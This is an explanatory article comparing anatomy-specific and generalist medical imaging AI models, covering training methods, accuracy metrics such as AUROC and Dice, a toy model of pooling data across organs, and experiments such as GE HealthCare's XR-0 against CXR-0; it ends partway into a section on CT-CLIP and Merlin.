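# Anatomy-specific and generalist medical AI models: accuracy, coverage and cost

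## What anatomy-specific and generalist medical models are

Medical AI models differ in how much of the body they cover. Developers train an anatomy-specific model, or specialist, for a single organ or body region, such as the retina, the breast or the chest. They train a generalist medical model on medical data from many body regions and intend it to work across them. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, learns mostly from non-medical text or images before it is applied to medicine. Researchers have compared these models mainly on medical images (scans, microscope slides and photographs).

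Suppose an emergency department wants software that checks every abdominal CT scan for urgent problems and alerts a radiologist to the suspicious ones. It could buy a separate tool for each problem, such as the one the Israeli company Aidoc makes for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. Or it could buy one tool that covers many problems, which Aidoc has been allowed to sell in the United States since January 2026. This newer tool flags eleven findings, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction, obstructing kidney stones and pelvic fracture, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's summary of its decision (FDA, 2026). The full system adds three findings from earlier clearances, and Calcalist's *FDA clears Aidoc's foundation-model AI for broad clinical triage* presents it as a replacement for separate single-purpose tools. Some products fall in between.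 A competitor, a2z Radiology AI, covers 26 findings on CT of the abdomen and pelvis, but these are split across three devices, each with its own definitions and tests, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026).

Aidoc's eleven-finding tool is much broader than its dissection tool, but still too narrow to be called a generalist medical model. It accepts only CT, covers only the trunk, and only flags findings, so a clinician still has to read the full images.

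### Four kinds of breadth

Part of the trouble is that "broad" can refer to at least four things. One is the range of body regions a model covers. Another is the number of findings, meaning diseases or injuries, that it can recognise within a region. A third is the range of imaging types: X-ray, CT, MRI, pathology slides (thin slices of tissue under a microscope), retinal photographs. The last is the range of tasks, such as detecting a disease, outlining an organ or lesion (which the field calls segmentation) and drafting a written report. A model can score high on one of these and low on the rest, as real examples show when they run from one organ to no anatomical limit at all:

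- The diabetic retinopathy model of 2016, which *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) counts among the early clinician-level systems, covers one organ, one imaging type and one disease.
- BRAVE, the model in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), covers only breast pathology slides, but its developers tested it on 30 classification tasks from before surgery to after it.
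- Aidoc's First Read accepts only chest X-rays but drafts the text of the report, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).
- The product a2z-Drafter detects 182 findings and supports report drafting across the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis, a2z Radiology AI (2026) announced, all of it on CT.
- XR-0, which Singla, Koos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model*, learned from 1.15 million images of many body regions and handles tasks from classification to report writing, but only on X-rays.
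- TotalSegmentator, a 2023 tool that *FleXray* (2026) cites in its own work on X-ray segmentation, outlines 104 anatomical structures on CT, and outlining is its only task.
- The two nnFoundation models, which Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) present in *nnFoundation*, learned from 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes of the whole body; their developers tested them on segmentation, detection, classification, report generation and image retrieval.
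- DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained on ordinary photographs, and GPT-5.4, which accepts images as well as text, have no anatomical scope of their own.

A model can be broad in the body regions it covers but narrow in the tasks it performs, or the reverse. First Read covers only the chest but writes prose, while TotalSegmentator covers most of the body but only draws outlines. Some designs are also hard to place on the scale from anatomy-specific to generalist. *OrganLens* (2026) describes a single CT model that takes an organ's identity as an extra input and produces eleven organ-specific representations, so it is both a broad model and a set of organ models.

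People tend to call a model "generalist" when it is broader than the kind they have in mind. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Super-Generalist*, call a model a specialist if it learns from expert outlines of particular lesions, and a generalist if it learns from scans paired with radiologists' reports. One of their generalists, Merlin, works on abdominal CT, so it is anatomy-specific in the sense used here. Their own model beats such generalists after they add lesion outlines to its training. This is good evidence that outlines help, but it doesn't show whether scans of the head or the knee would help a model of the abdomen. In *Domain beats generalist where it counts*, the radiology company Harrison.ai argues for "specialised" models, by which it means medical-imaging models as opposed to generalist AI. A claim that specialists beat generalists therefore can't count for or against anatomy-specific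 models until the reader has checked what both terms mean in that source.

### How developers build these models

The oldest way to build these models is supervised training from scratch. Developers collect images, experts label each one, and a neural network that starts with random weights adjusts them batch by batch until its outputs match the labels. nnU-Net, a popular segmentation method, trains a new network this way for every dataset. The trained model can only do the task its labels describe. *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (Moor, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on chest X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia or not. The model can detect pneumonia but cannot write the report that a radiologist would.

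Pretraining adds a stage before this, usually one without labels. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, describes the main methods. In masked autoencoding, developers hide patches of each image and train the network to reconstruct them, which it can do well only if it has learned what anatomy normally looks like. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and dissimilar outputs for different images. A variant trains the network to match images with their accompanying text. These methods all produce an encoder, a network that turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises its content. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once this way on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

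Developers commonly adapt a pretrained network in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on labelled examples of the task, which changes its weights. With a frozen encoder, they leave the pretrained weights unchanged, run their labelled images through the encoder, and train only a small classifier on the resulting embeddings. This takes little compute and can work with few labels, but the classifier can use only the information in the embeddings. If the encoder learned during pretraining to discard the faint texture that marks an early tumour, the classifier can't recover it, but fine-tuning might.

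The way a model is built is a poor guide to how narrow the finished product is. Aidoc fine-tuned both of its tools from a foundation model, including the one that flags only aortic dissection. BRAVE's developers started with Virchow2, a model for slides of many cancers, and pretrained it further on breast tissue. A foundation model can also be a specialist from the start, and most of those for X-rays cover only the chest, as Singla and colleagues complain. Another review, *Foundation models for radiology* (2025), contrasts foundation models with "traditional narrow AI", but the first term describes how a model is trained and the second how widely it can be used, and these vary separately. In any comparison of a specialist with a generalist, it matters whether training included other body regions, and at what stage.

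### How researchers measure accuracy

According to the FDA summary for Aidoc's eleven-finding tool, the company tested the tool's detection of appendicitis on 280 scans. Three senior radiologists had judged 141 of them positive and 139 negative.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the tool flags. It was 97.9% for appendicitis, which is 138 of the 141, so the tool missed three. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the tool correctly leaves alone: 97.8%, or 136 of 139, so there were three false alarms. ("Healthy" here means free of appendicitis. Many of the negative scans showed some other disease.)

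Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common the disease is, but the share of alerts that are correct does. Half the patients in the test had appendicitis. If 20 of every 1,000 patients scanned in an emergency department had it, the same tool would raise about 20 correct alerts and about 21 false ones. False alarms also add up as a tool checks for more findings. The eleven specificities in the FDA summary range from 95.7% to 99.3%, and their product is about 76%. If the errors were independent, roughly one in four scans with none of the eleven problems would still be flagged. Real errors probably cluster on the same difficult scans, which would lower that figure. Eleven separate tools with the same specificities would have the same problem.

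The software produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises a flag. Lowering the threshold tends to increase sensitivity but reduce specificity. For appendicitis, Aidoc's tool missed one case and raised 16 false alarms at its most sensitive setting, and missed five cases and raised no false alarms at its most specific. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. Suppose two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The diseased patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. Zhang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 90.1% over 54 diseases on abdominal CT, against 84.9% for the best of the models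 they call generalists, which means the better model ranks about five more pairs in every hundred correctly.

The usual measure for segmentation is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes, expressed on a scale from 0 to 100. If a radiologist's outline of a tumour contains 100 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), the model's contains 80, and the two share 72, the score is 2 × 72 / 180, or 80. The same error lowers the score more for small structures. An outline that misses three voxels of a ten-voxel lesion scores 82, while one that misses three voxels of a thousand-voxel organ scores 99.8. A model can therefore score high on a benchmark that averages over the whole body while doing badly on the lesions that matter most to a patient.

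### Why early models were narrow, and the proposal of 2023

The first medical AI systems to match clinicians each performed one task. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* lists systems for diabetic retinopathy in 2016, skin cancer in 2017 and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 2019. One reason for their narrow scope is that labeling is slow and expensive, because doctors must do it and privacy rules restrict who may see the images. A developer who could afford only one set of labels could build a system for only one task.

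Regulation also encouraged narrow models. The FDA clears a device for the uses stated in its application, and under the 510(k) route the maker has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA cleared Aidoc's eleven-finding tool by comparison with the company's own dissection tool, but the new tool still needed a separate test of 280 scans for each finding, with a goal of an AUROC above 95%. Pretraining without labels doesn't reduce this testing, because each new finding needs another set of scans on which experts have settled the right answer, however broad the underlying model is.

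In April 2023, Moor and colleagues proposed a new class of model, generalist medical AI, in the journal *Nature*. They noted that the FDA had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for one or two narrow tasks, and they expected generalist models to largely replace these. A generalist model would have three abilities that existing systems lacked in combination. A user could set it a new task in plain English, with no retraining. It would accept and produce any mix of images, health records, laboratory results, genomic data and text. It would also represent medical knowledge formally, so that it could reason about cases unlike any in its training data. These abilities go well beyond covering more body regions. Dogra and colleagues have since made a related case for radiology alone, as Carey reports in *Experts propose generalist radiology AI framework*.

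The proposal was openly a forecast, since no model of the time had all three abilities. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of its two senior authors, also co-founded a2z Radiology AI, whose triage devices still flag fixed lists of findings. In September 2026 Harsy and colleagues put the number of approved medical algorithms at over 1,400 and described them as typically trained from scratch for a single task. That count includes every older device still approved, so it is a poor guide to what companies are building now.

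Whether hospitals should want generalist models depends on three questions. The first is whether a model trained on a single region, such as the abdomen, is more accurate on CT scans of that region than a model trained on the whole body, and whether the answer changes with the amount of data. The second is how reliable each kind is on images unlike its training data, since every model eventually receives images from a scanner, hospital or body part that the data lacked. Researchers call this problem distribution shift. The third is how much each kind costs to build, buy and run, and whether clinicians use it once they have it.

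## Why training on more body regions can raise or lower accuracy

Suppose a developer has CT scans of the liver in which experts have outlined every tumour, and could add outlined scans of the kidneys, pancreas and lungs. Some of what a network learns from the extra scans also applies to the liver. Edges look much the same everywhere, vessels branch and brighten with contrast dye in most organs, and scanner noise blurs tissue texture in similar ways. A network needs many examples to learn these features well, and the extra scans provide them. But a normal kidney brightens differently from a normal liver, and kidney tumours differ from liver tumours, so some of the patterns learned from the extra scans are wrong for the liver.

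Patterns learned from the wrong organ can lower accuracy a lot. *ReVision3D* (2026) trained a lesion-finding model on liver CT and ran it unchanged on 30 patients with kidney tumours, where it found 16% of the lesions (uncertainty range 3–30%). A model trained the same way on kidney scans found 58% (41–77%), with about as many false alarms. The sample is small and the ranges are wide, but they don't overlap.

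Training on more organs therefore raises accuracy when the gain from having more data exceeds the loss from that data being less relevant. A simple statistical model makes this tradeoff exact.

### A toy model of pooling

Suppose the developer wants to estimate one number for the liver, such as how much darker a tumour is than the healthy tissue around it. Each of n liver cases gives a measurement with noise variance s². The specialist approach averages these n measurements, with an expected squared error of s²/n. Another m cases from other organs are equally noisy, but the true value in those organs differs from the liver's by D.

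If the developer averages all n + m cases, the noise contributes only s²/(n + m). However, a fraction m/(n + m) of the cases centre on the wrong value, which shifts the average by that fraction of D. The pooled error is

s²/(n + m) + (m/(n + m))² D²

The first term is variance and the second is squared bias. Compared with the specialist average, pooling lowers the variance by s²/n − s²/(n + m), which simplifies to s²m/(n(n + m)). Pooling is better when the bias term is smaller than this saving, and after cancelling, that means exactly when

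D² < s² (1/n + 1/m)

If m is very large, adding the other organs helps roughly when D is smaller than s/√n, the specialist's typical error. So the more liver cases the developer already has, the more similar the other organs must be to be worth adding.

Simple pooling weights every case equally, but a developer who knows D can do better by choosing the weights. The specialist's error is a = s²/n. The average of the other organs' cases, used alone as an estimate for the liver, has error b = s²/m + D². A mix that puts weight w on the other organs and 1 − w on the liver has error (1 − w)²a + w²b, because the two averages are independent and the liver average has no bias. The best weight is w = a/(a + b), which gives an error of ab/(a + b). This is below both a and b, and it is never above the pooled error, because pooling is the mix with w = m/(n + m).

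With s = 1, the three approaches compare as follows.

| Liver cases (n) | Other cases (m) | Difference (D) | Liver only | Simple pooling | Best mix | Best weight on other organs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 | 73% |
| 100 | 900 | 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.033 | 0.0080 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.05 | 0.00010 | 0.0020 | 0.000096 | 4% |

Simple pooling puts 90% of the weight on the other organs in every row. With 100 liver cases and a small difference D, pooling cuts the error by more than two thirds. When D is four times as large, pooling more than triples the error. The last row has the same D and the same ratio of liver to other cases as the top row, but 100 times the data. There, pooling is about 20 times worse than using the liver cases alone, because more data reduces noise but not bias.

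The condition also implies that a few cases from other organs help even when many would hurt. With n = 100 and D = 0.2, the pooled error falls until the developer has added about 14 other cases, and from 34 onwards it exceeds the specialist's. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found the same pattern in deep networks. In one task, the networks had to tell photographs of birds from photographs of cats, with rotated bird and cat photographs as the extra data. Slightly rotated images always helped. With images rotated by 60 or 135 degrees, the error first fell and then rose, and it was higher with 20 rotated images per upright one than with fewer. More pretraining, data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the training images) and tuning of the training settings did not remove the effect.

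### What the best mix requires

The main theoretical argument for training a model broadly and then specialising it is that fine-tuning works in a similar way to the best mix, though it doesn't compute a weighted average. The developer starts with a network trained on all the organs and adjusts it towards the target organ, slightly if there are few target scans and more if there are many. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl, 2023) gives a more specific reason to train in this order. Under some conditions, a fine-tuned network tends to rely on a small subset of the features it learned in pretraining. In one type of network, fine-tuning also benefited from features that were only correlated between the two tasks, while training on both tasks at once did not.

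The "never worse" guarantee assumes the developer knows D. *A Class of Geometric Structures in Transfer Learning* (2022) proves a version for linear regression that needs only an upper bound on the difference between the two sources. Without such a bound, the guarantee fails. In *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) note that the developer has to estimate D from the same scarce target data, and that for independent sources this is at least as hard as estimating the target quantity itself. When D has to be estimated, no method of mixing can beat the specialist at every value of D. In their simulation with 1,000 cases from each source and s = 1, a mix with an estimated weight beat the unbiased estimate up to a D of about 0.06. The mix performed worst somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15, where the difference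 is large enough to reduce accuracy but too small to detect reliably.

Studies also disagree on whether a developer with plenty of target data should ignore other sources. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a classifier's error and chose the weighting of target and other data that minimises it. In their example, with values close to those of a product-review dataset, the best weight on other sources drops to exactly zero once there are about 3,130 target examples, even if the other data are infinite. In the toy model, the best weight gets small but never reaches zero. De Silva and colleagues' trained networks agree with the toy model, with a best weight on the target data very close to 1 but never exactly 1. They also found that the upper limit was too loose to follow the true error in their example. The practical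 advice is similar either way, because the benefit of giving other data a weight of 1% or 2% will rarely be worth the cost of collecting them.

Accuracy also depends on which organs the developer adds. *Sufficiency-principled Transfer Learning via Model Averaging* (2025) ranks sources by their estimated distance from the target and builds nested groups, starting with the nearest source. For example, a developer could try adding the kidney and spleen before the brain. But Ben-David and colleagues also show that a mixture of sources can resemble the target more closely than any single source. In the toy model, if one organ differs from the liver by +0.2 and another by −0.2, an equal mixture has no bias. So a very broad dataset is not necessarily more biased than a slightly broad one.

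### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when extra data makes a model worse at the target task. *Help Me Help You* (2024) gives an extreme example in which the best rule for the source data is the opposite of the best rule for the target, and there are more source cases than target cases. A model trained on the pooled data learns the source's rule and gets every target case wrong, while a model trained only on the target cases gets them all right.

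Extra data with much noisier labels can cause negative transfer even when the same rule is best for both body regions. In the toy model with D equal to zero, 100 liver cases and 900 others, simple pooling would still be less accurate than training on the liver cases alone if the noise variance of the other cases were more than 11 times that of the liver cases. This is a concern in medicine because a developer may have a small set of tumours confirmed by biopsy and a large set of labels that software extracted from old reports. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, recommend giving more weight to the cleaner task. A weighting scheme based on their theory raised the average AUROC on a public chest X-ray dataset by 0.4 points.

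Negative transfer is hard to predict. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) notes that nobody knew how different two datasets had to be before it occurred, or whether the difference was the only cause. It can occur even when both datasets are medical. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) reports that pretraining on a poorly matched type of medical image can give worse results than pretraining on ImageNet, which contains ordinary photographs, though ImageNet's larger size may be part of the reason.

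### Scans with missing labels

Few datasets outline every organ, which causes a problem for broad models that specialist models mostly avoid. The survey *Multi-organ segmentation* (2023) explains that the public dataset LiTS outlines only the liver and its tumours, while KiTS outlines only the kidneys and their tumours, and both mark everything else as background. This works for a model that segments only the liver, because it can correctly treat kidneys as background. But if a developer combines the two datasets to train one network for both organs, the labels conflict, because kidneys are marked as background in the liver scans and as kidneys in the kidney scans.

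One remedy is to change the training penalty, or loss. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal loss and exclusion loss for partially supervised multi-organ segmentation*, observe that when only some organs are outlined on a scan, "background" is a merged label that covers both true background and any organ nobody outlined. Suppose only the liver is outlined, and at a voxel inside the kidney the network gives a probability of 90% to kidney, 6% to background, 2% to spleen, 1% to pancreas and 1% to liver. The ordinary loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled class, here background, so the network gets a heavy penalty of −ln 0.06, or about 2.8, for a correct answer. The marginal loss first adds up the probabilities of everything "background" might include, which gives 99%, so the penalty is only about 0.01. Shi and colleagues also added an exclusion loss, which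 uses the fact that organs can't overlap. If an expert marked a voxel as liver, the network should not call it kidney.

One experiment used five abdominal CT datasets, one with all the target organs outlined and four with only one type of organ outlined in each. Separate networks for each organ, trained on that organ's dataset plus the fully outlined one, reached an average Dice score of 90.0. A single network trained on all five datasets reached 92.1 with the marginal loss and 93.1 with the exclusion loss. This is good evidence that partly labelled scans of neighbouring organs can help. But no combined network was trained with the ordinary loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much the missing labels would have lowered accuracy.

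The marginal loss keeps the network from learning that an unlabelled kidney is background, but it doesn't teach the network where the kidney is on a scan with only the liver outlined. The main alternative is pseudo-labelling, in which an existing model fills in the missing outlines and the developer trains on the result. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) did this for CT, MRI and cone-beam CT, keeping every original expert outline and refining the machine-made ones over several rounds of training. *Optimal Transport Metric Learning for Feature Alignment in Partially Supervised Segmentation* (2026) warns that the new network can learn the old one's mistakes even if the developer tries to filter out the bad outlines. *ExiST* (2026) describes a compromise in which several independent networks propose outlines, and the method stops treating voxels as definite background where those networks suggest an unlabelled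 organ may be present.

The best remedy seems to depend on the task and the network. In *Comparison of Loss Functions for Robust Deep Learning-based Echocardiography Segmentation* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, the marginal loss gave the highest average Dice score with two network designs, but a different loss was slightly better with another. Phitidis, Smithard and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of training strategies using partially labelled datasets*, compared six strategies on brain MRI and found pseudo-labelling the most effective. The task was to outline recent and old stroke lesions and white matter hyperintensities, a sign of small-vessel disease. Both look like bright patches on the scans used. Only 475 training scans had expert labels for both, but including partly labelled scans gave 602 with hyperintensity labels and 823 with stroke labels.

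Missing labels are harder to handle for lesions than for organs. Almost every abdominal scan contains a liver, so a developer knows the liver is there even when it is unlabelled, but a kidney without tumour labels may or may not contain a tumour. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded organs without lesion labels from part of their training, so that their model was not penalised for finding lesions in them.

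### Resolution and capacity

Graphics processors can hold only a limited number of voxels in memory, so developers of networks that process 3D scans usually cut each scan into blocks. They must choose between small voxels, which preserve detail, and large blocks, which show the surroundings. A block of 128 voxels per side covers 12.8 cm if the voxels are 1 mm wide, but only 6.4 cm if they are 0.5 mm wide. The developer of a specialist model can choose the best compromise for one organ and crop away the rest of the body, while the developer of a generalist often picks one setting for everything. Shi and colleagues converted all their scans to voxels of 1.5 × 1.5 × 3 mm, although the original pixels were between 0.44 and 1.04 mm wide. In a scan with 0.7 mm pixels and 1 mm slices, this conversion replaces about 14 voxels with one. The lost detail matters little for outlining a liver, but a 3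 mm lesion would be about two voxels wide and one deep.

This drawback is partly avoidable. In *MedNeXt-v2*, Roy, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2025) pretrained a network on 18,000 CT scans using blocks of 128 voxels per side, then fine-tuned it for each task with blocks of 192 per side, which hold more than three times as many voxels. Fine-tuning took a fifth as many training rounds as pretraining, which made the larger blocks practical.

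Capacity, meaning how much a network can represent, is the other limit. If the network is too small for all the organs it covers, learning one leaves less capacity for the others. Roy and colleagues also tried doubling the number of channels in each layer, which increases capacity but needs more memory. Wu and colleagues show that too much capacity has a drawback as well. They studied networks with a part shared by all tasks and a separate output for each. In the linear case, once the shared part has as many dimensions as there are tasks, the network can fit each task separately. The tasks then don't interfere with each other, but a task with few examples gains nothing from the rest.

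### Where the toy model fails

The toy model uses one number for every organ, which is the extreme case of too little capacity. A deep network can usually identify the organ from the image, so it can learn one rule for the liver and another for the kidney while sharing the features that detect edges and vessels. The bias from extra organs could therefore be much smaller than the formula suggests. The formula is most realistic for small networks and for tasks where the organ is hard to identify from a small block of the scan.

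The toy model also treats the difference between organs as a single number, D, but the kind of difference can matter too. Wu and colleagues built artificial tasks whose correct rules were almost identical, and extra data still hurt when its inputs varied in different directions from those of the target task. In *Features are fate* (2024), Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff prove that standard measures of the distance between two datasets need not predict whether transfer will work. In their theory, transfer depends on whether the features learned in pretraining can express the target task. This fits a finding on brain MRI in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) that pretraining on brain scans was not enough to make a model's features consistent across datasets. Broader pretraining helped with image contrast but not clearly with subtler anatomy.

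In their simplest case, which is useful for understanding frozen encoders, Tahir and colleagues pretrain a linear network on one task with unlimited data, freeze its features, and retrain only the last layer on n examples of a second task. The angle θ between the two tasks' true rules measures how much they differ. The expected error is sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2), where σ² is the noise variance. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not, because the frozen features can't represent the part of the new rule that differs from the old one.

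With an angle of 30 degrees, noise variance of 0.04 and 500 input dimensions, the frozen network has an error of 0.25 on 250 target examples, against 0.54 for a network trained from scratch. With 1,000 examples, the frozen network's error is still 0.25, but the error of the network trained from scratch falls to 0.04. Fine-tuning can bring the error below 0.25 because it also changes the features. So when target data are plentiful, testing only frozen encoders can make broad pretraining look worse than it would after fine-tuning.

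## Experiments that vary the body regions a model is trained on

The most direct way to measure how extra body regions affect accuracy is to train the same network twice, changing only the regions in the training data. Singla and colleagues at GE HealthCare came close to this with X-rays. They trained XR-0 on 1.15 million images of regions across the whole body, and CXR-0 on only the chest images from the same collection.

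### XR-0 and CXR-0

The images came from 12 clinical sites in four countries, and the most common body parts were the chest, spine, knee, foot, breast and pelvis. Both models used the same network, which has about 86 million weights, and started from random weights. They were pretrained without labels using the DINOv2 method, which combines matching different crops of one image with predicting hidden patches. Singla and colleagues then froze each encoder and trained a small classifier or decoder on top of it for each test.

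They also ran two outside models of the same size through the tests. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million natural images. RadDINO, a chest model, started from DINOv2's weights and was then trained on 882,775 chest X-rays.

| Test | XR-0 (whole body) | CXR-0 (chest) | RadDINO (chest) | DINOv2 (natural images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chest findings, all labels (AUROC, %) | 84.5 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
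| Five chest findings, 1% of labels (AUROC, %) | 80.2 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Pneumothorax, all labels (AUROC, %) | 77.9 | 79.7 | 81.8 | 74.4 |
| Abnormal arm, hand or shoulder, all labels (AUROC, %) | 87.0 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 88.2 |
| Fracture localisation (mAP50) | 26.0 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 19.7 |

The five chest findings, which include an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, come from CheXpert, a public dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The limb test uses MURA, a public set of upper-limb X-rays that radiologists labeled normal or abnormal. In the last row, the model must draw a box around each fracture, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the reference box by at least 50%. The score, mAP50, runs from 0 to 100.

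On the chest, the two GE models scored similarly, and neither led consistently. On CheXpert, CXR-0 led by 0.8 points when the classifier was trained on all the labels, and XR-0 led by 1.2 points when the classifier was trained on 1% of them. This roughly fits the pooling condition, since data from other regions should help most when target data are scarce. The pneumothorax results fit it less well, because CXR-0 led at every label fraction, by 0.6 points with 1% of the labels, 0.3 with 10% and 1.8 with all of them. The pneumothorax test set had only 424 images, 177 of them positive, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 2.3 points by the usual approximation. The error on the difference is probably smaller, because both models were tested on the same images, but a 1.8-point lead could still be chance.

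Outside the chest, XR-0 consistently outperformed CXR-0 by a wide margin. It beat CXR-0 on MURA by 4.4 points with all the labels and by 6.0 points with 1% of them, and it scored almost twice as high on fractures. The fracture test had only 169 images, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is unsurprising, since CXR-0 was not trained on images of arms.

DINOv2 beat both GE models on MURA at every label fraction, even though it was trained on no X-rays. Singla and colleagues suggest this may be because its training set was much larger. RadDINO is also a chest model, but it beat CXR-0 by 3.0 points on MURA and by 7.3 on fractures, most likely because its training started from DINOv2's weights. If so, a chest model can get much of the benefit of broad training by starting from a model trained on ordinary photographs. Part of XR-0's lead over CXR-0 on limbs would then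 come from training both from scratch, which few developers would now do for a chest model.

### How far the comparison isolates breadth

XR-0 was trained on more images than CXR-0 as well as more kinds of image, so any difference between them could come from the number or the variety. The size of the chest subset is also unclear. One passage describes XR-0 as trained on 380,000 images, 220,000 of them frontal chest X-rays, which contradicts the 1.15 million given elsewhere and may describe the subset. A cleaner design would add a third model, trained on a whole-body sample no larger than the chest subset. The difference in number hardly matters for limb tasks, because more chest images would not have shown CXR-0 joints such as the elbow. It matters a lot for chest tasks, where XR-0's extra images could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by training on more body regions.

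Other researchers can't repeat the experiment either, because the pretraining images are private. So are the pneumothorax images and an image-quality dataset on which XR-0 did particularly well. The published score tables have no confidence intervals.

The paper concludes that chest-specialised models such as CXR-0 and RadDINO do better at detecting chest disease and at segmentation. This is mostly right for RadDINO, but not for CXR-0 on segmentation, where XR-0 had a higher Dice score in 10 of the 12 chest comparisons and trailed by 0.4 and 0.3 points in the other two. XR-0 was also slightly better at finding the region of a chest X-ray that a sentence describes, and at writing chest reports, where it scored higher on every measure of overlap with the radiologist's text. On chest images, CXR-0 won most of the classification tests and XR-0 won most of the others. Oddly, the pneumothorax results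 split this way too, with CXR-0 better at detecting the condition and XR-0 better at outlining it.

With a more complex decoder, starting weights again made more difference than the range of body regions in the training data. DINOv2 scored 62.7 on outlining pneumothorax in the private set, against 54.9 for XR-0 and 52.0 for CXR-0. RadDINO, which started from DINOv2's weights, scored 61.4.

Image resolution had an even larger effect. Singla and colleagues unfroze XR-0 and trained the whole network to detect and outline pneumothorax. The AUROC was 88.1% with images 518 pixels on a side, the size used in pretraining, 92.5% at 1,022 pixels and 94.9% at 1,540. This 6.8-point gain is almost four times the gap between CXR-0 and XR-0 on the same disease. Training on outlines also helped. At the original resolution, a classifier that used only the encoder's summary of the image reached 81.5%, and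 one that also learned from outlines reached 88.7%. Adding a second public dataset at the highest resolution raised the AUROC by only 0.2 points.

The experiment didn't include CXR-0 at the higher resolutions, so it is unclear whether that model would have gained as much. But the result is further evidence that developers can fit a broad model's resolution to one organ during fine-tuning.

### Whole scans against single organs

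A model can also be narrow because its developers crop each scan to the region around one organ. In *From Volumes to Slices*, Chiu and Chen (2026) compared training on these crops with training one model on the whole abdomen to grade the kidneys, liver and spleen. Their dataset had 3,147 CT scans of patients with abdominal injuries, with each of the three organs labelled as healthy, slightly injured or badly injured.

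The comparison used two starting points. In the first, the network began with weights learned from ImageNet's photographs. In the second, it was pretrained on unlabelled abdominal CT. Given a random crop from a slice, it had to predict how much the crop overlapped each square of a fixed grid, which it could do only by learning where things are in the abdomen.

| Starting point | Input | Competition score (lower is better) | Mean average precision | Precision | Recall |
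|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Whole scan | 0.413 | 59.5 | 60.8 | 49.4 |
| Photographs | Single-organ crops | 0.394 | 58.3 | 54.3 | 52.7 |
| Abdominal CT | Whole scan | 0.378 | 61.0 | 66.7 | 53.9 |
| Abdominal CT | Single-organ crops | 0.397 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 53.8 |

With pretraining on photographs, each approach scored better on two of the four measures. With pretraining on CT, the whole-scan model scored better on three, and the 0.1-point difference in recall was well within the reported spread. Chiu and Chen call the whole-scan approach "definitively superior across all metrics", which is fair for the CT-pretrained results except on recall.

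Pretraining improved the whole-scan model a lot but the cropped models hardly at all. Chiu and Chen think this is because pretraining taught the network to use relationships between organs, most of which a crop removes. That seems plausible, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the wider view from that of shared training on three organs, and they ran this comparison with only one network. A clearer, practical benefit of a whole-scan model is that it doesn't need a separate segmentation step, which might fail on a badly torn spleen.

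*OrganLens* found that training a chest CT model on organ outlines helped much more than adding organ-guided crops. Without organ-specific training, the model had an average AUROC of 79.8% on the public dataset CT-RATE. Adding the crops and training the network on organ outlines, so that it could predict where each organ was, raised this to 85.6%. On a second chest dataset, the average rose from 71.1% to 76.7%. Leaving out only the crops lowered the average by 0.3 points on CT-RATE and 0.6 on the second dataset, so nearly all of the benefit came from the outlines. Of the model's eleven organ representations, the one for the organ matching the abnormality did best for 15 of 16 abnormalities on CT-RATE and 18 of 22 on the second dataset.

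The two studies are compatible. A network performs better when it can identify the organ it is processing, and it can do this while still using the rest of the scan.

### A chest model and an abdomen model away from home

Researchers trained CT-CLIP on CT-RATE, a dataset of chest CT scans taken without contrast dye, and Merlin on abdominal CT scans from Stanford taken with contrast dye. Both models learned to match scans to their radiology reports, so a user can test for a finding with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The software checks whether a scan's embedding is more similar to the embedding of a phrase such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) or to that of "no pleural effusion".

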